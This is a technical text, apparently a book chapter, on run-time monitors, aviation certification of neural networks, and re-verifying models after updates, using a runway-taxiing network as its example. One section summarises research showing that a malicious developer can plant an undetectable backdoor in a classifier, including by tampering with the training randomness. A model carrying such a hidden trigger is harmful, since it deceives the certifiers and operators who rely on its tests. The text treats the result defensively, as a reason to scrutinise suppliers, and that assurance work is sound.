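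Conformal anomaly detection sets the alarm threshold for any such score, using the same argument about ranks as conformal prediction. The engineer computes the scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$ of $n$ normal inputs that played no part in building the detector. A new input with score $a$ gets the value

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: a_i\ge a\}}{n+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $p\le\varepsilon$. With 999 normal inputs and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this happens when at most nine of them are as strange as the new one. If the new input is exchangeable with the others, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. With only 99 normal inputs, $p$ can't fall below 0.01, so a detector with $\varepsilon=0.001$ would never raise an alarm.

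A 1 per cent false-alarm rate per image is too high for video. At ten images a second, a three-minute taxi run contains 1,800 images and would produce 18 false alarms on average. The engineer can instead score each normal run by its strangest image and compare whole runs. Ninety-nine independent normal runs are then enough to limit the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent per run.

A monitor can also accumulate evidence over several images, for example by multiplying the values $\tfrac12p^{-1/2}$. Each value averages 1 for normal images, is 5 when $p=0.01$, and is 0.5 when $p=1$. If the images are independent, the product has at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever exceeding 100 during normal operation. But successive images are almost identical, so a harmless shadow with $p=0.01$ would push the product to 125 after three images, or 0.3 seconds.

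The conformal guarantee limits false alarms, but not how many dangerous inputs the detector misses. If the score measures only brightness, the detector will miss a freshly painted second line on the runway, no matter how many normal images the engineer collects. A better score helps catch the kinds of anomaly engineers have thought of, but testing it on known anomalies can't prove that it will catch a new kind.

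An out-of-distribution detector also doesn't reliably catch errors, because it only checks whether an image is unusual. If the network reads an unusual image correctly, the alarm stops the aircraft unnecessarily. The network can also misread ordinary images. TaxiNet got the heading wrong in 9 per cent of bright images, and a detector that treats bright images as normal would miss most of those errors. The detector therefore works best alongside a monitor that checks the network's outputs or the aircraft's movement.

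### Missed errors and false alarms

If a component errs in 1 run in 100, it makes 100 errors in 10,000 runs. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of errors and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of good runs catches 95 of these errors and misses 5. It also needlessly stops 198 of the 9,900 good runs, so about a third of its 293 alarms are justified.

Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed errors and increases false alarms. The table shows three hypothetical settings of one monitor.

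| Errors caught | False alarms in good runs | Missed errors in 10,000 runs | Needless stops | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 20 | about 50 | 62% |
| 95% | 2% | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 99% | 10% | 1 | 990 | 9% |

Moving from the middle setting to the most sensitive one prevents four missed errors and causes 792 more needless stops. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 198 times as bad as a needless stop, which is probably not the case for a delivery robot that hits a kerb but may well be for an aircraft that leaves the runway.

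The figure of 5 missed errors holds only if the 95 per cent applies to the component's own errors in representative runs. Because these errors are scarce, engineers may be tempted to measure the monitor on artificial faults instead. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor catches at least 95 per cent of real errors, they need to test it on 59 independent errors and it must catch them all. At one error in 100 runs, collecting 59 errors takes about 5,900 runs.

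Suppose instead that they test the monitor on artificial faults in ordinary light. In service, 500 of the 10,000 runs take place in low sun, where the component makes 80 of its 100 errors. The glare also affects the monitor, which catches only 40 per cent of those errors. It misses 48 errors in low sun and 1 of the other 20, so 49 errors go undetected instead of 5. Nearly one low-sun run in ten contains an undetected error. If the monitor failed in every case where the component did, all 100 errors would remain and the monitor would add only false alarms.

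A monitor can share some of the component's weaknesses even if it uses a different kind of sensor. Fog, for example, can affect both a camera and a laser scanner. An engineer can look for shared weaknesses by breaking down the monitor's misses by condition, as with the component's own failures.

### When no safe backup exists

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that every handover ends safely. Let $b$ be the probability that the backup fails after a handover, and suppose that every missed error causes harm. With the original monitor, 10,000 runs produce 293 handovers, so the expected number of harmful runs is

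$$5+293b.$$

If the backup fails once in 100 handovers, there are about 8 harmful runs. If it fails in half of them, there are about 152, which is more than the 100 without a monitor. The monitor reduces the number of harmful runs only if the backup's failure rate is below $b=95/293$, or about 32 per cent, which is also the share of alarms that are justified.

A more accurate component therefore needs a more reliable backup. If the component errs only once in 1,000 runs, the same monitor catches 9.5 errors and raises about 200 false alarms in 10,000 runs. Only 4.5 per cent of its alarms are justified, so a backup that fails in more than 4.5 per cent of handovers does more harm than good.

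In the intersection study with both a car and a pedestrian, the backup was hard braking whenever no action was acceptable. Bouton and colleagues state that hard braking is always safe in that scenario, but the simulation has no car following closely behind. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop too, but stopping on an active runway puts it in the path of other aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, and a conventional autopilot is a useful backup only if it can still land the aircraft or hold a safe course without the failed component.

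If no backup is safe in some state, the monitor has to intervene before the system reaches that state. For example, it can keep a car out of a narrow tunnel unless the car can drive through without its learned component. This restricts the operational design domain, and the monitor must reliably predict where the danger begins. If the restriction rules out too much of the intended use, the developers have to reduce the component's error rate, which usually means changing the training.

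## What certification asks about how the model was built

The methods described so far produce evidence about a finished model, such as a failure rate or a robustness proof. Before an aircraft with a learned component can enter service, its maker has to convince a certification authority, which will usually ask how the software was developed as well as how it performs. The framework that EASA is drafting also requires evidence about the data and the training, so an outside measurement alone wouldn't satisfy it. A competing approach starts from properties of the finished product and lets the applicant choose how to demonstrate them.

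### Why authorities ask about development

For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous failure once in 10 million, and a major failure once in 100,000. Under the zero-failure formula, confirming the limit for major failures at 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or four months on 100 simulators running in real time. Confirming the limit for hazardous failures would take the same simulators 34 years.

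Aviation engineers therefore don't assign failure rates to software errors. They give each piece of software a level based on the consequences of its failure, from A for catastrophic to E for none, and develop it more rigorously at the higher levels. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they trace the code to requirements and check how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, for example, the tests must run every statement.

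These checks reveal little about a neural network. Processing a single image runs nearly every statement in an ordinary network's program, because the program does the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows. Nobody can trace one of the runway network's two million weights to a requirement either. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their planned standard for machine learning in aviation, says the standard should fill the gap left when training produces a detailed design that engineers can't trace directly to what the system has to do.

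### The W-shaped process

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the data and the training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process behind it. The report comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. Applied to the runway network, the steps would be:

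1. **Requirements management.** Engineers derive the component's requirements from those of the aircraft, for example a distance error of at most 1 metre on dry runways in daylight.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and process images that match these requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the performance metrics, the candidate architectures and the rule for selecting a model, and set up the software and hardware.
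4. **Model training.** They train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and select one.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the selected model on the test set, estimate how well it will do on new images, and pass its failures on to the aircraft's safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model for the target hardware.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check the deployed model's accuracy, execution time and memory use.
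8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against its original requirements.

The steps form a W when drawn as a diagram, descending and rising once for the trained model and again for the deployed one. Conventional aviation standards already cover the steps at both ends.

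Suppose an aircraft maker buys a finished network and receives its weights but no data or training records. The table shows which steps the maker could still carry out.

| Step | Possible with only the finished model? |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | Yes, for the buyer's own aircraft |
| Data management | Only for the buyer's own test data |
| Learning process management | No, the supplier made these choices |
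| Model training | No |
| Learning process verification | Largely, with a new test set |
| Model implementation | Yes |
| Inference model verification and integration | Yes |
| Independent data and learning verification | No, not for the training data |
| Requirements verification | Yes |

The buyer can replace the supplier's test with its own, which may well be more trustworthy. Cima and colleagues stress that developers should not use the test set for training or selection, and must carefully control any comparison of several models on it. Suppose a supplier has 20 networks that each misread 5 per cent of images, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. The standard error of each result is about 0.7 percentage points. If the networks' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 3.7 per cent on average, so a supplier who reports only that figure understates the error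 rate by about a quarter. Testing the chosen network on new images would remove this bias.

Testing the deployed model requires no knowledge of the training either. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after the model moves to the target hardware. If an engineer proves that converting the model never changes a distance estimate by more than 2 centimetres, every original estimate with an error below 98 centimetres stays within the 1-metre limit. Comparing the original and converted models on sample images gives only a statistical version of this claim.

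The remaining steps concern choices the supplier has already made. No test of the network can establish how the supplier labelled its images or which conditions it left out.

### What EASA asks of a reused model

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 2, March 2024) turns this process into objectives for applicants. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, and Level 2 covers systems that work with them as a team. The paper's use cases include an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing. EASA states that the objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but applicants can already use them to prepare for approval.

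The concept paper allows an applicant to reuse a trained model, including a commercial off-the-shelf one, after assessing the effects of reuse. The applicant must compare the model's intended behaviour, design domain and performance with the new application, and check that adequate documentation exists. For an off-the-shelf model, the applicant must also analyse its functions and deactivate those that the aircraft won't use. This is straightforward for a detector that outputs separate scores for runways, vehicles and birds, since the component can ignore the bird scores. An unwanted sensitivity to shadows that is spread across the weights is much harder to deactivate.

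Developers who train their own networks can face a smaller version of this problem, because many start from a large network that someone else trained on general photographs and adapt it with their own images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this can improve calibration, so a developer may get a better network by starting from weights trained on data the project never controlled.

The concept paper also has a chapter on safety risk mitigation, for cases where learning assurance and explanations of the model's behaviour leave too much risk. The applicant can then add a layer of protection, such as run-time assurance. This helps with a known weakness in the evidence, but objectives that require training records remain incomplete if those records are missing.

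In one situation, EASA does accept checks of a tool's outputs in place of evidence about how the tool was developed. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For example, if surveyors check every position label that an AI tool produces, an error in the tool will reach the aircraft only if they miss it. The runway network is different because nobody can check each distance estimate before the aircraft steers by it, and a test covers only a sample of the network's outputs.

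### Drafts still awaiting adoption

None of the documents specific to machine learning is a binding aviation rule yet. EASA published its first Notice of Proposed Amendment on the subject, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The relevant part of the Act includes requirements on the quality and governance of training, validation and test data, so a European framework that ignored training data would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

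Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules two decisions for 2027, one on the specifications and one on general material explaining how to comply.

A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a trade press report, said this proposal would follow in 2026, but Ryan still described it as a future step in September. Unlike the general specifications, these changes also require action by the European Commission, which EASA's plan schedules for 2027. Changes for some other areas follow in 2028.

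EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA invited comments until 12 August.

The planned industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its joint committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and, in August 2025, was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on its use and on reinforcement learning are targeted for June 2027.

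The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and don't change afterwards, and only up to level C. If the safety assessment gives the runway network level A or B, its developers can't use the standard unless they change the aircraft's design, for example by adding an independent backup that justifies a lower level for the network.

In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Applicants in both the United States and Europe therefore have to agree early with the certification authority on what evidence it will accept for each project.

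### Judging the finished product by its properties

The Overarching Properties are an alternative that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has explored with NASA and industry. Holloway (2019), in the NASA report *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three properties that an applicant would have to demonstrate:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want the system to do.
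- **Correctness:** the implementation meets that definition under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

An FAA study has applied these properties to a runway alignment system. For the runway network on the taxiing aircraft, intent would require more than a limit on the distance error. If an airport has painted a new centreline beside a faded old one, the definition of intended behaviour has to state which line the aircraft should follow, or exclude such runways from the design domain.

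The tasks that make machine learning attractive can be hard to define completely. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, cite perception in degraded visual environments as a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. An engineer can easily define the correct distance from a centreline in fog, because the line's physical position doesn't depend on visibility, but it's harder to define how much fog the network must cope with.

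Non-intrusive evidence is best suited to showing correctness. An engineer can use failure-rate tests, robustness proofs and trials of the whole aircraft without knowing how the supplier trained the network. The evidence still has to cover all foreseeable conditions, so 3,000 successful tests on dry runways don't support claims about wet ones.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show. In conventional software, an engineer can find the code for a maintenance mode and show that it can't start in flight, but generally no one can identify which weights in a trained network the intended behaviour doesn't need. Suppose one unit stayed at zero on all 3,000 test images. It might be redundant, or it might respond only to something missing from those images, such as an orange snow plough. The test images alone can't show that the unit is harmless, though a verifier could prove that it stays at zero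 throughout a defined region of inputs.

The Overarching Properties don't prohibit evidence about development. If the supplier can show that its training images included hundreds of snow ploughs with correct labels, the applicant can use this in the argument. The applicant could also use independent tests with snow ploughs without ever seeing the training images.

### The case for examining data and training

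Knowing how a network was trained helps an assessor judge how far its results on a set of images extend beyond those images. EASA goes further in its September 2026 paper, stating that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Taken literally, this is too strong, because anyone can measure a network's behaviour on a set of images without knowing where its weights came from.

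Suppose the runway lights are on in every wet-runway image in a supplier's training set. The network may have learned to use the lights to find the edges of a wet runway. If a buyer's wet-runway images also come from dark evenings, with the lights on, the buyer will measure excellent performance, but the network may fail on a wet afternoon with the lights off. An assessor who can see the training data can find that no wet-runway images have the lights off and order a test for that situation.

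In principle, the buyer could find the problem by testing every combination of conditions, but ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 failure-free images for each combination, or about 306,000 in total. The training data can show which combinations most need testing, but only if someone recorded the relevant conditions.

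A dishonest supplier makes testing even less reliable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a malicious developer could add a hidden trigger that changes a classifier's decision. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model could not feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version, so a hundred times more testing would make no practical difference.

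However, the same work shows that, for certain simple kinds of network, a developer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and that this backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data. To rule this out, an assessor would need to control or reproduce the training run. Certification normally relies on some trust in the developer, so the result is a stronger reason for caution about unknown suppliers than for collecting more records from established ones.

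### The case for giving the product more weight

Even perfect records of how a network was built don't determine how it behaves. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks with the same data and procedure but different random starting points. The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed on harder tests. One of these tests was to detect eye disease in images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

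An assessor who approved only the training process would have approved all of these networks, including the worst. Testing each finished network under the conditions of use would have revealed the differences between them. The result also counts against relying on ordinary held-out tests, on which the networks scored nearly the same. It supports testing a product thoroughly in varied conditions more than it supports dropping questions about the data. In the eye-disease example, an assessor could have used a list of the camera types in the training set to identify the test that mattered.

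Supporters of property-based certification also argue that detailed process rules become outdated. A rule written for supervised learning may fit poorly when developers adapt a large pretrained network with a few hundred images. The planned ED-324 standard, for example, leaves reinforcement learning to a later version. By contrast, a requirement to keep the aircraft within 2 metres of the centreline applies whatever technique developers use.

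In practice, the two approaches overlap. The W-shaped process includes tests of both the trained and the deployed model. The ED-324 committee describes its draft as a process built on objectives but also as performance-based, because safety in machine learning depends on reaching performance thresholds and accepting some error.

EASA's approach and a property-based approach differ mainly in how they treat missing evidence. Under EASA's approach, an applicant who can't explain where the training data came from has not completed part of the work, even if the network passes every test, but under a property-based approach the same applicant may still succeed by demonstrating the properties in other ways.

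The case for accepting product evidence alone is fairly strong for a narrow task with modest consequences, such as taxiing slowly in daylight at one airport, because an engineer can list most of the relevant conditions and test each one. The case is much weaker for a network that has to recognise any obstacle at any airport, since nobody can list everything it might encounter.

### AMLAS and the road-vehicle document

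AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how to combine evidence about development and performance in one safety case, an assurance case about safety. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of its safety case.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component's performance and robustness.
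3. Specify and collect data for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for the main choices.
5. Verify the model independently.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test it there.

Each stage adds claims and evidence to the safety case. In the data stage, developers have to show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for the intended use. Balanced data can contain unequal numbers of examples from different conditions. For example, if wet runways make up 5 per cent of operation but are much harder to read, developers might make them 30 per cent of the training images. The failure-rate estimate still has to weight them at 5 per cent.

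The developers must not have access to the verification data. This helps a buyer, who can collect verification data that the supplier has never seen. The buyer can also define the scope and requirements, verify the model and test it in the aircraft, but depends on the supplier for the training data and the reasons behind the training choices.

A safety case makes such a gap visible. If the claim "the training data covers the design domain" has no supporting evidence, the buyer has to argue explicitly that testing in each listed condition makes that evidence unnecessary, rather than just substituting a high test score. The authority can then challenge that argument.

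ISO/PAS 8800 covers similar topics for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard. The safety consultancy exida (2025) lists clauses on assurance arguments, safety requirements, data, verification and validation, and measures during operation. A separate clause covers confidence in the software tools used to develop the AI system. A car maker that buys a finished network would therefore face many of the same questions as an aircraft maker.

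### A model sold without its training data

Suppose an aircraft maker buys the runway network to automate taxiing in dry daylight at two airports. The supplier delivers the weights and a description of the inputs and outputs, but keeps its training data and records secret. The buyer has assigned level C to the component in its safety assessment.

The buyer should first identify the exact version under assessment, for example by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. It also needs test images that the supplier can't have used, such as images recorded after delivery. If the images come from a public dataset, some may have been in the training set, and the buyer can't check without access to that set. Suppose 30 per cent of the test images were used in training, and the network misreads 0.1 per cent of those but 2 per cent of new ones. The measured error rate would be 1.43 per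 cent, well below the true 2 per cent.

The buyer again needs 2,995 independent images without a failure to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Collecting them takes 75 days if the buyer records 40 taxi runs a day and, to be cautious, counts only one randomly chosen image from each run. The table shows what the buyer could then claim.

| Claim | Evidence the buyer can produce | What is missing |
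|---|---|---|
| The distance error exceeds 1 metre on fewer than 1 in 1,000 images | 2,995 new images without a failure | Evidence for conditions outside the test |
| Small pixel changes barely affect the estimate near chosen images | A formal proof using the weights | Evidence about fog, glare and other large changes |
| The deployed model is accurate and fast enough | Tests on the target hardware | Nothing specific to the training |
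| The aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline | Taxi trials with the complete system | Evidence for rare events absent from the trials |
| The training data covered the design domain and had correct labels | None | The data, or an independent audit of it |
| The supplier followed a controlled training process | None | Training records |
| The network contains no hidden trigger | Tests and inspection, which give limited confidence | A trusted or reproducible training run |

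Under a property-based approach, the buyer could make a reasonable argument for correctness at the two airports, but its argument for innocuity would remain weak. Under EASA's draft approach, the buyer would lack evidence about data management, the learning process and independent verification of the training data, no matter how many more images it tested.

An audit could fill part of the gap without revealing the data to the buyer. EASA suggests that authorities ask early what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. An auditor at the supplier's premises could count the training images for each runway condition and check a random sample of labels. If all 299 labels in a sample are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all labels are wrong. The supplier would need to agree to the audit before the buyer signs the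 contract, because the buyer has little leverage afterwards.

If the supplier refuses, the buyer can reduce its reliance on the network. EASA wants the assurance effort to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. For instance, the network could show its distance estimate to pilots who steer by looking outside. This reduces the evidence needed only if the pilots keep looking outside, and EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much.

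The buyer can also add a detector for unfamiliar images. According to Cima and colleagues, guaranteeing performance on new data requires checking that inputs match the distribution identified during development. Without the training images, the buyer can still build a detector from its own test images. These are arguably a better basis here, because the buyer's failure-rate claim applies to images like those it tested.

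The most thorough remedy is to train a replacement on the buyer's own images and surveyed positions. The buyer could then document every step from data collection to deployment, but it would need a new dataset and might end up with a less accurate network. If it used the supplier's network to label the images to save on surveying, the replacement would learn that network's errors as if they were correct answers, and an auditor would have to trace the labels back to the original network to find the source of those errors.

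## Keeping the evidence valid after the model changes

Suppose the buyer of the runway network has completed its 2,995 failure-free tests, and the supplier then delivers an improved version with the same inputs and outputs. Those tests were run on the old network, so the buyer can either repeat all the work on the new one or find out how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Why evidence belongs to one version

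An engineer can't check a change to a network in isolation, the way they could check a maintenance mode in conventional software, because the same weights contribute to nearly every output. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that most updates to a network disturb the weights in one or many layers, whereas changes to a program are often local.

Evidence can also become invalid while the weights stay the same. A new routine for resizing the camera images changes the ML component, and a new conversion tool changes the deployed model. So the buyer needs to record a fingerprint of the weights and the versions of the processing code, conversion tool and hardware.

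A change to another system can cause the same problem. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates each patient's surgical risk and another, which monitors patients on the ward, uses that rating to set its alarm threshold. If the first supplier recalibrates its risk scores, the ward system may receive inputs outside the range it was validated for. It could then miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed the ward system itself.

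Some evidence doesn't depend on the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed the worst case, in which the network can output anything, so their guarantee holds for every version of the network as long as the controller and the aircraft stay the same. A new version can still change how often the monitor stops the aircraft.

### What each change requires

The table shows what an engineer has to redo after five common changes. "Comparison" means measuring how often the old and new versions give different outputs.

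| Change | Failure-rate test | Proofs | Calibration | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New labelled test | Run again | Redo | Rebuild any that read activations |
| Fine-tuning | New labelled test, including the original conditions | Run again | Redo | Rebuild any that read changed activations |
| Repair | New labelled test, or a comparison | Run again, starting from the old proof | Redo | Rebuild any that read activations after the edited layer |
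| Compression | Comparison, if the versions rarely differ | Run again, starting from the old proof | Redo | Reset the thresholds |
| Conversion to target hardware | Comparison on that hardware | Keep if the margin exceeds the largest output difference | Check on the hardware | Check thresholds and timing |

Retraining can change every weight, even with the same data. D'Amour and colleagues found that the differences may appear only on tests under difficult conditions, so the engineer has to repeat those tests too.

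Fine-tuning continues training a finished network on a new, usually smaller dataset. A network fine-tuned on wet runways may get worse on dry ones. Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA. This is still intrusive, because the additional weights change the function from inputs to outputs.

A provable repair restarts the count of failure-free tests. If the old network passed its test, however, the old count can still support a weaker claim about the repaired network through a comparison of the two. Compression includes quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes connections. Conversion can change outputs through rounding or the order of calculations.

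Calibration is usually quick to redo because the image labels do not depend on the model. The engineer runs the new version on the same calibration images and either recomputes the conformal scores or recounts the errors in each leaf of the uncertainty wrapper. This needs no new labels if the developers did not use those images for the update.

Monitors vary more in how much rebuilding they need. If a repair changes only the last layer, the Gaussian process on the taxiing aircraft still receives the same activations, and the engineer only has to recompute the network's errors on its 600 images. After retraining, the activations have different meanings, so the Gaussian process needs new features as well. A laser scanner that measures the distance to an obstacle needs no rebuilding, but the share of the component's errors that it catches has to be measured again, because the new version makes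 different errors.

### Re-using a proof

A complete verifier spends much of its time searching for splits that make its bounds tight enough. The same splits often still work after a small change to the weights.

For the small network with output $y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$ and $x$ between −1 and 2, splitting the range at $x=0$ proved that $y$ stays below 0.5. If an update changes the two output weights from 1 and −1 to 1.02 and −0.99, the output is still 0 for negative $x$ and is $0.03x$ for positive $x$, so it never exceeds 0.06. The verifier can reuse the old split to prove the property again without a search. If the update instead changes the weights to 1.3 and −0.9, the property is false because the output reaches 0.8 at $x=2$.

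*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* stores a compact record of the splits that helped most and uses it to guide verification of the updated network. This was up to 43 times faster than starting again. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar idea to a different kind of solver. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first looks for a new one in the same branch. Many old results carry over after a small change to the weights, but few may if the change fundamentally alters the network's behaviour.

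*MUC-G4* (2025) is designed for compressed networks. For each branch that the verifier has ruled out, it keeps a minimal set of constraints that contradict each other. In tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, 17.4 per cent of these sets remained fully valid after compression, and many others remained partly valid. For some pruned networks, the old proofs did not usefully guide the search.

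These methods all check the new weights, so a successful run produces a new proof. Re-use saves computation without weakening the guarantee. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a related method that speeds up repeated questions about one unchanged network by up to 1.9 times. The method stores combinations of active and inactive units that can't occur, but those combinations may become possible once the weights change.

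Sometimes a proof about the old model still holds for the new one because its margin is large enough. Suppose a verifier has shown that the correct class leads by at least 0.3 throughout a region, and that conversion changes no score there by more than 0.1. The lead can shrink by at most 0.2, so the decision stays the same. Rounding also affects Lipschitz networks, because a rounded orthogonal matrix is no longer exactly orthogonal. If rounding raises the Lipschitz constant of each of 50 layers from 1 to 1.001, the network's constant rises to about 1.05, and every certified radius shrinks by about 5 per cent.

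### A failure-rate bound without new labels

If the new version fails on an input, then either the old version fails on it too or the two versions give different outputs. Let $d$ be the probability that they differ. Then

$$\Pr(\text{new fails})\le\Pr(\text{old fails})+d.$$

Nobody needs the correct answer to see that two outputs differ, so the engineer can measure $d$ on unlabelled inputs.

Suppose 2,995 failure-free tests have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the old version fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. The engineer runs both versions on 29,956 new images and finds no difference, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that $d$ is below 1 in 10,000. The new version's failure rate is therefore below 1.1 in 1,000, with 90 per cent confidence because each of the two bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. For 95 per cent confidence overall, the engineer can require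 97.5 per cent for each bound, which takes 3,688 labelled and 36,887 unlabelled images.

The runway network outputs a distance. Almost any update will change the last decimal places, so the engineer can ignore differences up to a tolerance, such as 2 centimetres. To support a claim about errors of more than 1 metre, the old test then has to use the stricter limit of 98 centimetres.

For a classifier with one correct answer per input, disagreement also gives a lower bound. Whenever two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, so

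$$\Pr(\text{new fails})\ge d-\Pr(\text{old fails}).$$

If the old version fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs and the new one disagrees with it on 1 in 100, the new version is wrong on more than 9 in 1,000, so an engineer can reject the update without labelling any images.

Both measurements must describe the same operational profile. A low failure rate on dry runways can't be combined with rare disagreement on wet ones to estimate failures in either condition. The unlabelled images must be independent of each other. At one image per taxi run and 40 runs a day, 29,956 images take about two years to collect, though recordings from the old version's time in service may already contain them. The images must not include any used to create the update. Some quantization tools, for example, choose the rounding to suit a sample of images, and the versions would probably differ less on that sample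 than on other images.

Small updates can add up. If ten updates each add 1 in 10,000 to the bound, it doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The bound then also rests on eleven separate measurements. If each has 95 per cent confidence, together they guarantee only 45 per cent confidence overall. It is better to compare each candidate directly with the version that passed the labelled test.

### How often versions disagree

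*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) measured disagreement for 715 pairs of classifiers and developed a procedure for approving updates. The table shows the median disagreement for some of the changes.

| Change | Disagreement | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new random seed | 0.00% | 0.00 points |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.00% | 0.00 points |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 0.05% | 0.00 points |
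| Retraining with 10% of labels corrupted | 0.51% | 0.05 points |
| Retraining with 30% of labels corrupted | 1.52% | 0.84 points |
| Halving the rank of the weight matrix | 15.08% | 14.14 points |

Halving the rank is also a form of compression, so an engineer can't assume that compression is harmless.

The very low figures for retraining probably don't apply to whole networks, because these classifiers were only final layers on top of fixed image or text features. When Balachandran fine-tuned language models with LoRA in 70 further pairs, disagreement reached 31 per cent. A median of 0.00 per cent also doesn't establish a rate below 1 in 10,000. One dataset had only about 870 of its 3,482 documents available for measurement, and finding no disagreement among them shows only that the rate is below about 0.34 per cent.

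When disagreement is too high for the simple bound, only the images on which the versions disagree need to be labeled. Suppose two traffic-sign classifiers disagree on 300 of 30,000 images. An inspector labels these 300 and finds that the new version is right on 180, the old one on 100, and neither on 20. The new version therefore makes 80 fewer errors than the old one, so its error rate is about 0.27 percentage points lower. On the other 29,700 images, the versions are either both right or both wrong, so those images don't affect the difference.

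*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses this to test every new version automatically. If versions differ on at most 10 per cent of inputs, the system needs 2,188 labels per update to estimate the change in accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 99.99 per cent reliability. Estimating one network's accuracy that precisely from an ordinary random sample requires more than 46,000 labels.

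Balachandran's procedure also lets the engineer check the result continuously and stop as soon as it is clear. For harmless updates with more than 1 per cent disagreement, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 with random sampling. However, an approval showed only that the update raised the error rate by less than 1 percentage point. For a network that fails once in 1,000 inputs, the failure rate could rise to almost eleven times its old value. Such a network needs a much smaller tolerance, and the reduction in labels might then be different.

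The procedure also assumes that conditions stay the same during the comparison. When Balachandran simulated sudden changes, the 95 per cent intervals missed the true average difference at some point in 16 per cent of runs. Starting a new interval every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5 per cent of intervals.

### Using one test set for several versions

An engineer may test a network, reject it, and test the developers' next version on the same images. Each test leaves the network being tested unchanged. But if the developers keep trying until a version passes, the test helps to select the final network and so becomes part of how it was built.

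The zero-failure formula gives a network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at most a 5 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests. If developers try 20 such networks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the engineer has to allow each version only a 0.25 per cent chance:

$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05/20)}{\ln(1-0.001)}=5988.5,$$

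which means 5,989 tests without a failure.

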